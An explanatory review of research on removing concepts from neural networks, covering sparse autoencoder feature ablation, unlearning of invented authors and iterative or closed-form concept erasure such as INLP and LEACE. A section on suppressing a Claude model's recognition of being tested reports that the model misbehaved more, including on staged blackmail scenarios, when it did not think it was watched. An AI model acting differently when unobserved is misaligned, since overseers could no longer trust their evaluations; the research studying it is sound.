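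The neurons also reflected levels of category. Of those common to "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% also belonged to "animal", against 8% or less in two comparisons designed to estimate chance overlap. For sports, the share was 76%. This overlap could arise because "dog" contains "animal" as a part, or because the model is disposed to infer "animal" from "dog". The sentences may also explain some of it, since texts about dogs and texts about cats both tend to mention pets and owners.

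Overlap between similar concepts fits prototypes and exemplars, which both rest on similarity, a little better than it fits theories. A feature on the list for one concept is therefore probably also active for other concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared the 80 most active neurons in Gemma 2 2B for each of four parts of speech and found that about 38% were common to all four, against about 18% for SAE features. An SAE therefore makes it easier to target one concept, but some damage to similar ones remains likely.

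Some SAE features look like stored exemplars. The "short" feature has its own copy of a general property, just as a remembered robin includes its own feathers. The features that cover the years respond most strongly near particular values and fade with distance, like similarity in Nosofsky's formula. This is weak support for the exemplar account, because the sparsity penalty tends to produce such features whether or not the network stores exemplars. Better evidence would come from items like Medin and Schaffer's cards, for which closeness to the average and closeness to known members lead to opposite predictions. Shani and colleagues did not aim to decide between the two accounts.

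These results neither support nor challenge the theory account directly. Similarity ratings and category lists mostly involve ordinary cases, in which beliefs about causes and resemblance lead to the same answer. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to examine a model's features while the model reads about an animal like those in Keil's studies, and test whether the model's inferences depend on the features for the animal's original kind or those for the kind it now resembles.

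## What happens when a concept's features are switched off in a model?

Switching off SAE features while a model runs has almost completely removed an ability in some experiments and had no visible effect in others.

### One feature and one question

In an early experiment in 2024, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virus research and bioterrorism. Gemma 2B got 44% right. Guessing would get 25%, so some of its right answers were probably luck. To find the questions it could answer reliably, the researchers asked each one with its four options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 that the model got right every time.

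The filter excludes lucky guesses and any bias towards the letter A, but it keeps questions the model can answer from the options alone. When Farrell and colleagues deleted the question and showed only the options, Gemma 2B still chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions. One clue is length, since the longest option is correct for 42% of the full set. If an edit makes the model miss one of those 39 questions, it may have disrupted a tendency to pick long answers rather than knowledge of biology.

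They then took a single feature from the middle of Gemma 2B that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Their test question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option was that human activity exerts selective pressure on bacteria, and the feature was active mainly on that option's words.

Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature at −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15, the right answer began to lose probability to one wrong option, and at about −20 the model gave that option a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest natural strength on these questions was about 11, so reversing the answer took a negative value almost twice that size. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell only when the clamp went below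 −30.

A probability above 0.99 can hide a real loss, though. With two options, a probability of 0.99 means that the right one leads by ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 in the model's raw scores. If zeroing the feature cut that lead by 1, the probability would fall only to 0.97. So the result shows that the model could answer without this feature, but the feature may still have contributed.

### Does negative clamping remove knowledge?

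The clamp does not seem to have simply removed what the model knew about selection in bats. Removal should have left the model guessing, and its 5 right answers in 24 orders are close to the 6 or so expected from guessing. But guessing would not explain why the model was 99% sure of one particular wrong answer in the original order. Farrell and colleagues raise the possibility that a clamp replaces old information with new instead of destroying it. For other questions and features, the answer changed in anywhere from 2 to 24 orders.

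Another explanation is that the clamp changes how the model represents the answer options. A strongly negative value marks natural selection as absent from a phrase that is plainly about it, so the model may no longer match the right option to the question. The model could fail to choose that option even if its knowledge of natural selection were unchanged.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the edit matters. In this control, the biology features still determined when the edit happened, but each edit moved the activation along the direction of another feature, chosen at random. If random directions work as well as the biology features' own, the SAE is only detecting biology, and any sufficiently large disturbance at that moment produces the wrong answers.

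In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing random directions removed far fewer right answers than suppressing the concept's features, and did more damage to predictions on ordinary text. But in Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the concept's features. The experiments also differed in the layer, the SAE and the way of choosing features, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results. For Gemma 2B, interference is a simpler explanation than removal. For Gemma 2 2B, the direction clearly matters, but this is not evidence that the concept was removed, because a push against "natural selection" could lead the model to wrong answers in a way that a random push does not.

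Clamping several features had a larger effect. For Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on text about bioweapons. Clamping the top 10 to 20 made the model miss a large share of the questions it had answered correctly before. Clamping 10 features worked better than clamping 20 or 50, because the larger sets added more errors on ordinary text. Another method retrains the model's weights to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Clamping harmed answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than this method did, but harmed predictions on web pages less.

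Farrell and colleagues conclude that zeroing features is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. However, their demonstration covers only one feature and one question, so it doesn't show what happens when every feature that carries the information is zeroed.

### Zeroing a whole group

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, came closer to doing that in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a prompt, such as a request for China's capital, and recorded the most active SAE features in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the words of the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed chains running through the network, and a few of these chains had most of the effect on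 the answer. For this prompt, one chain represented China and another represented capital cities.

The intact model gave Beijing a probability of 97%. With the China group set to zero, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin, and Beijing had at most 5%. The model still produced capitals but no longer tied them to the right country. With the capital group set to zero instead, the top answers were "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", none above 12%, so the model kept the country but not what was being asked about it. These results would be expected if a model lost one part of a question and kept the other. Setting the groups to zero was enough to produce them, without using negative values.

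Deng and colleagues also swapped concepts by zeroing one concept's features and amplifying another's. When they replaced China with Nigeria and asked about China's language, the model answered "English" with 71% probability, and Yoruba and Igbo were among the next most likely answers. Across ten countries, such swaps gave the intended answer 96% of the time. Swaps are weaker evidence of removal than zeroing alone, because the amplified features may mask what remains of the original concept.

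Swaps worked much less often with verbs. Swapping one verb for another worked 48% of the time. Swapping the requested operation, for example from "first letter" to "past tense", worked 23% of the time overall and never when the new operation was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. When the researchers tried to swap in "sink", the model gave the past tenses "sought" and "slid", so the supposed "sink" group may have represented words that begin with "s". Deng and colleagues suggest that the past tense, which every verb has, is too general for the model to handle with a specialised group of features.

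Ablating one group and testing the model on everything else showed how much other knowledge was damaged. Ablating country groups left accuracy on the other country facts at or near 100% but lowered it to 93% on word translation, perhaps because countries and languages share some features. This drop is a small sign of the predicted damage to neighbouring concepts. Ablating verb groups lowered accuracy to 63% on other verb questions, 64% on translation and 73% on country facts.

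Labels were a poor guide to the right features. None of the features in the groups for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, so a search of the dictionary for that word would have missed them. Deng and colleagues instead chose many of the groups based on the effects of ablating them. Some of the success therefore results from how they chose the groups, although the swaps also worked on prompts with different wording.

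### Nine features and a task

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also set features of Gemma 2 2B to zero, but only in one layer and at the last word of the prompt. In one of their tasks, the prompt gives pairs of words arbitrary labels, so "produce" and "smell" together might have the label "find". The prompt then presents a jumble of words containing one of these pairs, and the model has to give that pair's label. Hoang and colleagues found nine features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, regardless of the words used.

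On examples that the intact model always got right, ablating all nine features cut accuracy to 18.4%. As a control, ablating nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 different sets. Neither the number of features nor the size of the disturbance can explain this difference.

The nine features seem to support a procedure, probably one that finds something earlier in the prompt and reports what goes with it. They do not represent a concept like "bird". Four of the nine were also among the five that Hoang and colleagues found for a random-word copying task, so ablating them probably disables a step that several tasks share.

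Factual knowledge was much more spread out. For facts about which country a city is in, a standard search for a small sufficient set of features in the same SAE selected 2,828 features. The two counts come from different search methods, so their ratio means little, but none of the features selected for facts was also selected for any of the tasks. Hoang and colleagues also found that ablating the same feature usually pushes the model's output in different directions in different contexts, so an ablation that removes the right answer on one prompt may have a different effect on another.

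The effect of ablation depended heavily on the kind of SAE. On the same layer and task, ablating 14 features of a second kind of SAE cut accuracy to 19.9%, but ablating 25 features of a third kind cut it only to 76.5%. A researcher who had used only the third kind might have concluded that the ability was too widely distributed to remove.

### Aircraft without their landing gear

In an image classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft, switching off single features changed no answers. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose eight SAE features that mostly respond to recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches where it was strongest and set the feature to zero, once in that patch alone and once across the whole image. The classifier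 gave the same answer in all 400 tests of each kind.

The corresponding parts of the pictures did affect the classifier's answers. Blurring the patch and its immediate neighbours changed the answer in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a similar area elsewhere in the same image. Blurring reduced the correct family's lead over its closest rival by 4.9 points on the classifier's internal scale, while zeroing the feature across the whole image reduced it by 0.11. If such effects simply added up, matching the blur would take more than 40 features with effects this size.

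The prototype account predicts this pattern, because an aircraft well above the threshold can lose one property and stay in its category. For example, 49 of the 50 patches on which the strut feature was strongest showed the same family of biplane, the DH-82, yet the classifier recognised the aircraft without that feature. There are other explanations. Blurring also removes details unrelated to struts and produces an unusual picture, so it may overstate how much the struts matter. The strut feature may also capture only some of what the network represents about struts. Sharma leaves the ablation of groups of related features to later work, which would show whether a DH-82 falls below the threshold when several are removed together.

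### One author among many

A privacy request may require removing a single person from a model. Researchers often study this with invented authors, because a model can have learned about them only from the training the researchers gave it. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) asked whether larger SAEs make it easier to remove one author and keep the others. They trained SAEs with between 4,000 and 64,000 features on every layer of four language models.

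For each author to be forgotten, they ranked the features by how much stronger they were on text about that author than on text about the others, and chose between 50 and 500 from the top. They weakened these features instead of switching them off. Each chosen feature's strength was multiplied by

w = exp(−4c)

where c runs from 1 for the top feature to 0 for the last one chosen. The top feature therefore kept about 2% of its strength and the last one kept all of it.

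They summarise each result as selectivity, the increase in the model's prediction error on the target author divided by the increase on the others. A value of 1 means the edit harmed both equally. The last two columns of the table give the damage as the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model chooses between at each step. Selectivity is an average over separate experiments, so it does not exactly equal the ratio of these columns.

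| Model | Features in SAE | Selectivity | Rise on the target author | Rise on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4,000 | 2.3 | 94.3 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 64,000 | 2.0 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,000 | 2.6 | 17.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 64,000 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4,000 | 1.1 | 20.6 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64,000 | 5.5 | 108.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4,000 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
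| Llama 3.2 1B | 64,000 | 6.1 | 132.7 | 23.8 |

Larger dictionaries made the edit more selective in the two largest models, by a factor of five in GPT-2 Large and two in Llama, but not in the smallest. Selectivity alone overstates the improvement. In GPT-2 Medium, it rose while the damage to the target author shrank to a fifth, so the edit became more precise mostly because it had less effect. In Llama, the edit with the largest dictionary was twice as selective but also did eight times as much damage to the authors it was supposed to spare.

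Hatua and colleagues attribute the improvement to better separation, meaning that fewer features are active on both the target author's text and other authors' text. They compared the 2,048 features that best distinguished each target author, and measured overlap as the number active on both kinds of text divided by the number active on either. As the dictionary grew, this overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large and rose to almost 1 in GPT-2 Small, as the explanation predicts. Llama fits the explanation less well, because between 4,000 and 16,000 features its overlap rose slightly from 0.91 to 0.95 while its selectivity rose from 3.1 to 4.4. When they counted every working feature instead, Llama's overlap fell steeply over that range. No layer was consistently the best place to intervene.

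Two details of the training make these results harder to interpret. In the GPT-2 models, the sparsity penalty weakened as the dictionary grew, so differences between dictionary sizes may partly reflect the change in penalty. The SAEs were also trained only on text about the authors to be kept, so they probably did not develop a feature for any author to be forgotten.

Even an SAE that has seen the target author may not isolate the relevant information, according to Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*. The standard training objective rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever varies most in the activations. If component j of the activations has energy Eⱼ (its average squared size) and the SAE captures a share Cⱼ of it, the reconstruction error is

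error = Σ Eⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

Zehavi and colleagues compared background text with target text in one layer of a Qwen model. The three main directions of the background text had 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the target text after removing the background. At that ratio, capturing another 1% of the background reduces the error more than three times as much as capturing everything specific to the target authors. The formula assumes that the components are uncorrelated, so it describes what training favours rather than what an SAE must do.

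Their remedy was to change the training. They rewrote the text about each author in many ways, and rewarded the SAE for giving the rewrites similar features and for giving other authors different ones. They then subtracted the selected features, with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α Σ aᵢdᵢ

Setting α = 1 sets the features to zero (zero ablation), and a larger α makes them negative. The five best features for an author were on average 1.9 times as strong on that author as on other text in the standard SAE, and 24.5 times as strong with the new training. In all three models tested, removing the standard features made the model much worse at other things as it forgot the author. Removing the features from the new training did far less harm.

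### Pictures without birds

Objects in pictures are easier to separate. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) compared several ways of finding the SAE features for an object in SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. The test used 20 objects, including birds and horses, in each of 50 artistic styles. To remove birds, Baker regenerated the 1,000 images with negative values for the bird features, then used a classifier to check which objects were still recognisable.

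Baker's method removed the object from 68% of the images that should have shown it, or 83% after a search for the best strength. An earlier method, SAeUron, reached 94% with a search that took much more computation. In all these cases, the classifier still recognised at least 97% of the other objects. A third method, designed for a different image model, removed the target from fewer than half the images and spoiled many of the others.

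Baker's automatic setting used the weakest push that would leave a linear probe at the edited layer detecting the object in no more than 5% of the patches where it had been visible, up to a maximum strength. The classifier still recognised the object in about a third of the finished images. Baker notes that the later layers still receive the word "birds" from the prompt and can use it to restore the concept. The number of images without birds therefore depends on the whole generator, not just on how well the edit worked at the layer where Baker applied it.

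### The concept of being tested

A model's recognition that it is being tested is a more abstract target than these, which are all things someone could point to or look up. It matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress this recognition, both in staged situations that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer conversations with an auditor.

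Hua summarizes the method in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, had become more active over the later stages of training. The researchers pushed the model's activations along these features and along directions found by contrasting pairs of statements, such as a statement that a scenario is fiction and a statement that it is real. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the features had also been active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

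The researchers measured how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test and how often it misbehaved. It mentioned this much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%. Transformer reports that Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. In 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

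The change in behaviour is good evidence that the model was using these representations, including when it did not mention them. It is much weaker evidence that the model lost the concept of a test, because a model can stop mentioning a test and still recognise one. Pushing away from "fiction" may also push towards "real", so the model may have been treating the emails as genuine rather than having no view about them. This is not a drawback for Anthropic, which wanted to see how the model behaves when it does not think anyone is testing it, but it resembles marking the emails as not fictional rather than leaving out whether they are fictional.

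### Why the results differ

The number of features ablated explains less of the effect than one might expect. In one task, Hoang and colleagues had a model complete rules about invented words. Ablating 78 features of one SAE left accuracy at 71%, whereas ablating 20 features of another left it at 18%. The effect depends on whether the ablated features include most of the signal that later layers use. Deng and colleagues zeroed features in many layers at once, which gave the network fewer chances to recompute "China" from what remained. Farrell and colleagues, like Sharma, edited a single layer.

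Redundancy also varies between concepts. When Deng and colleagues swapped countries using only the most influential feature for each, they succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 96% when they used whole groups of features. One feature therefore had most of the effect, which would be surprising if the model kept several full backup copies. In the aircraft classifier, by contrast, each part seems to contribute a little.

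How easily a concept can be removed seems to depend more on how much it shares with what the model has to keep than on how broad it is. Biology and birds gave better results than individual authors, but China, which is as narrow a target as an author, was among the easiest to remove. Ordinary text mentions China constantly and in distinctive ways, so an SAE is likely to learn features specific to it. The invented authors all came from the same process, have similar biographies and appear only in a small amount of extra training.

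Some of the apparent differences come from the controls. In Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, zeroing the ten most important features lowered a probe's accuracy at recognising actions in video by 9.3 percentage points, while zeroing ten random features did not lower it. But only 64 of that SAE's 6,144 features are active on each video patch. Ten random features would include an active one on only about a tenth of the patches, so this control was almost certain to show little effect. The same is true of Sharma's random features, which also had almost no effect. Hoang and colleagues' control is much more demanding because the control features they ablated were active about as often and as strongly as the ones they were testing.

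Ablation experiments need a separate control for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Zehavi and colleagues found that replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's other knowledge even before any features were removed, so they subtracted only the chosen features from the original activation. Deng and colleagues did replace activations with edited reconstructions, so some of the loss they observed could come from what the SAEs missed. The near-perfect scores on other countries make that unlikely for China, but it is harder to rule out for verbs, where ablation lowered accuracy on every task.

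## Does removing everything a linear classifier can read remove the concept?

Ablating SAE features requires a list of features, and the list may be wrong. Other erasure methods need only labelled examples, such as activations from sentences about birds and from sentences about other topics. They change the activations so that a chosen kind of classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart. Most target linear classifiers, which multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold.

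### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights form a direction w.
2. Project w out of every activation, so that this classifier gives them all the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project out its direction too.
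4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

Projecting out one linear classifier's direction is rarely enough to stop another from detecting the concept. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, which average (1, 1) for birds and (−1, −1) for other things, and the two groups are equally common. Within each group, the numbers vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. A good classifier gives the second number more weight because it varies less, so its weights are in the ratio 1 to 4. Projecting out (1, 4) moves the bird average to (0.71, −0.18) and the other average to (−0.71, 0.18). The averages still differ, so a second classifier can still do better than chance. Projecting out its direction as well removes the entire activation.

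Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. They used the 7,500 words that leaned furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned furthest towards "she". A linear classifier separated the two sets with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0% after the edit. Another kind of nonlinear classifier performed no better than chance, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier is weak evidence that a concept has been removed.

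The experiment also showed that word pairs chosen by people can miss much of the information a linear classifier uses. Removing ten directions based on pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "mother" and "father" still left a linear classifier with 80.7% accuracy, while removing ten directions that INLP had learned from the data reduced it to 54.4%.

### The exact condition and the smallest edit

*LEACE* replaced this loop with a single formula, based on a theorem about when linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess. This happens if and only if all the groups have the same average activation, which is the same as every number in the activation having zero covariance with every label.

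The theorem assumes a convex loss, meaning that the loss on an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. The usual training loss for classifiers is convex. A linear classifier's average score for birds is also its score for the average bird. Replacing every bird with the average bird, and every other thing with the average other thing, therefore never increases the classifier's loss. If the two averages are equal, the classifier receives the same input every time after this replacement and can only make a constant guess. If the averages differ, letting a constant guess vary slightly with the input along the direction between them reduces the loss.

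The edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale. The formula then subtracts the result from x.

With only two groups, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ)

where δ is the difference between the group averages and w is the best direction for reading the concept. In the bird example, δ is (2, 2), w is (1, 4) and μ is (0, 0). For the average bird, w·x is 5 and w·δ is 10, so the edit subtracts half of δ and gives (0, 0). The average of the other group also moves to (0, 0), while individual activations still vary around it.

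"Least change" refers to the average squared distance between original and edited activations. LEACE minimises it among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix, add a constant and meet the zero-covariance condition. This edit remains the smallest however the distance measure weights the directions. In the example, the average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE, 4.5 for projecting out δ in the ordinary way, and 7 for the two rounds of INLP. But a small average change does not guarantee that the edit preserves other concepts.

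In the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and better preserved which words were close to each other.

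### A concept that no linear classifier can read

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and is equally likely to be (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The concept is present when both numbers have the same sign.

- Average with the concept: [(1, 1) + (−1, −1)] / 2 = (0, 0)
- Average without it: [(1, −1) + (−1, 1)] / 2 = (0, 0)

The averages are equal, so the theorem's condition already holds. All the covariances with the label are zero, P is therefore zero, and LEACE leaves every activation exactly as it was. Yet the product x₁x₂ is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent. A neural network doesn't even need to multiply. Two ordinary units that turn negative totals into zero can compute

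max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

which is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they don't. The later layers of any language model have many thousands of units that could do something similar.

In this example, a linear rule can still be right more often than a constant guess. A rule that reports the concept only when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 is right for three of the four points, while a constant answer is right for two. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem is about loss, not the number of right answers, and the rule's one mistake raises the loss at least as much as its right answers lower it.

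Real activations contain similar nonlinear traces. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. Probes were scored by how often they ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the images used to fit the edit, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear probes scored between 0.54 and 0.55, because group averages estimated from a sample are slightly off. Small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

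### Reading gender from a word's neighbours

A concept can also survive in the cues that usually accompany it. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors by projecting out a direction based on pairs such as "he" and "she". In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained vectors that stored gender information in one number, which users could drop. Both groups measured bias by a word's position along the gender direction, and little bias remained by that measure.

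In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether gender could still be recovered. They excluded words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, then had a program sort the 1,000 most gendered remaining words into two clusters without telling it what to look for. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Vectors | Clusters that match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
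|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The edits changed how close words were to "he" and "she" but hardly changed how close they were to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The share of a word's neighbours that had originally leaned male still correlated with the word's original leaning, at 0.69 for the first set of vectors and 0.74 for the second.

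INLP removed more. After its 35 rounds, clusters of words no longer matched gender, but the correlation between the gender leaning of professions and that of their neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this correlation can persist even if the vector for "chemist" no longer contains gender, because "chemist" is close to other scientific words, which leaned male before INLP.

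So these results are better evidence that gender can be rebuilt from other information than that its representation was left untouched. The vector for "nurse" indicates a caring job, and a classifier that has learned that caring jobs are stereotypically female can use this to infer the word's gender association. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier learned the stereotype from its 1,000 labelled words, whereas a language model would already have it in its weights. To block the inference, an edit would also have to remove what "nurse" and "receptionist" have in common, which is part of what those words mean.

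### Erasing a concept distorts its correlates

Equal group averages are hard to achieve when the model must keep information that correlates with the erased concept. He and colleagues examined this with chest X-rays, where the goal was to erase whether the patient had a chest tube but keep whether a lung had collapsed. Chest tubes are a common treatment for collapsed lungs, and 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

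Suppose a linear score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. After the edit, every linear score must have the same average in both groups. One way to do this is to lower the score by 0.77 whenever there is a tube. A patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube then scores 0.23, close to the 0 of a healthy patient without a tube. Among patients known to have a collapsed lung, a low score now indicates a tube. He et al. prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when two properties are correlated. If a linear score carries information about the diagnosis, its average must differ between images with and without a tube, either overall or among patients with the same diagnosis.

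In one experiment, using LEACE to erase the tube lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73, but a neural network's score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. Probes that were told the diagnosis could still detect the tube, though their score fell from 0.87 to 0.77. Erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis left it about as detectable and raised the linear classifier's score for collapsed lungs back to 0.87.

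"Has feathers" correlates with "bird" even more strongly than chest tubes do with collapsed lungs. If LEACE erases "bird", any linear score for feathers has the same average for birds as for everything else, so it can't be accurate. Erasing a concept using its labels therefore also damages component features that nobody chose to remove. Later layers that read "has feathers" linearly lose that information, but nonlinear layers may still recover both "has feathers" and "bird".

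### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can read

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by using neural networks as the classifiers. It moves each activation to the trained network's decision boundary, where the network scores the labels equally, then trains a new network and repeats. Because the boundary is curved, different activations move in different directions.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) add a constraint on where an edit can move activations. They assume that natural activations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that an edit does less damage if it stays on that surface. In each round, the method finds the direction in which the current network's output changes fastest for a given activation. It then looks at the nearest natural activations, keeps only the part of that direction along which they vary, and moves the activation a short distance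 along it. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network, which may detect traces of the concept that the last one missed.

Avitan and colleagues tested this in 119 settings, 80 with images and 39 with text. The text settings combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each method, they took the strongest erasure that kept the loss of accuracy on a second concept, such as a person's profession, within a set limit. They then trained a new neural network to read the erased concept. The table shows how far the network's accuracy was, on average, from that of always guessing the more common label, in percentage points. It also shows the number of text settings in which each method stayed within the limit.

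| Method | At most 1 point of damage | At most 5 points of damage |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 (38 of 39) | 19.0 (39) |
| INLP | 15.2 (36) | 16.0 (39) |
| *Shielded Representations* | 11.5 (38) | 11.5 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.7 (33) | 0.1 (38) |

MANCE++ is the strongest version. Before the main loop, it applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. That second step would remove the sign-agreement concept, because the two numbers are positively correlated when the concept is present and negatively correlated when it is absent. But it would delete both numbers, when deleting either would be enough. If the concept is instead that the product of three numbers is positive, the two groups have the same averages and covariances, so neither preliminary step would remove it.

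The surface constraint matters, since a version without it left 6 to 10 points. Gender was the hardest text concept to remove because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ brought the fresh network down to chance in 3 of the 13 models with at most 1 point of damage, and in 12 with at most 5 points.

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they used one kind of probe, and the fresh network is of the same general type as those the method trained against. *LEACE* reports that earlier nonlinear erasers, each built around one mathematical family of curves, often failed against classifiers that used another. It conjectures that nobody can feasibly hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. Avitan and colleagues also measured only what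 probes could read, so their results don't show how a language model would behave if it continued from the edited activations.

### The price of perfect erasure

Suppose an edit did meet the condition of zero mutual information, so that no reader of any kind could recover the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper bound on what could survive. If X is the original activation, A the concept and Z the edited activation, then

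I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

H(X | A) is the information left in the activation once the concept is known. The four sign-agreement points carry 2 bits, and whether the signs agree accounts for 1 of them, so a perfect edit can keep at most 1 bit. Keeping only the first number reaches this limit, because that number is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whether or not the signs agree.

An edit can reach the bound if the groups have the same set of probabilities, as they do here with two equally likely points each. If the concept had three equally likely forms and its absence had two, perfect erasure would still be possible, but the paper's method would have to make some of the forms indistinguishable and would fall short of the bound.

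The bound counts bits regardless of what they mean. For example, identifying one of four birds and four vehicles, all equally likely, takes 3 bits. A perfect edit could give each bird the same code as one vehicle, pairing robin with lorry and penguin with tram. Any such pairing keeps 2 bits, the maximum possible. But a later layer trained on the original activations could not use a code that means "robin or lorry". The edit can therefore harm a working model much more than the theorem requires.

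Even if a concept is perfectly erased from one activation, a model may also be able to recover it by combining that activation with other information. He and colleagues give an example with two independent coin flips, where the edited activation records only whether they match. On its own, the activation contains no information about the second coin, but anyone who also knows the first result can work out the second. In a language model, the other information could come from another word in the same sentence.

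### Readable but unused

Probes can also mislead in the opposite direction, by reading information that the model ignores. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested six properties in BERT, including grammatical ones. For each, they trained a linear probe on the last layer, removed the property with INLP, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

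| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
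| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the removal mattered. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly all the information in them, and accuracy also collapsed in the random control. For the coarse parts of speech, the gap between 62% and 90% is good evidence that BERT was using something INLP removed. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered fully.

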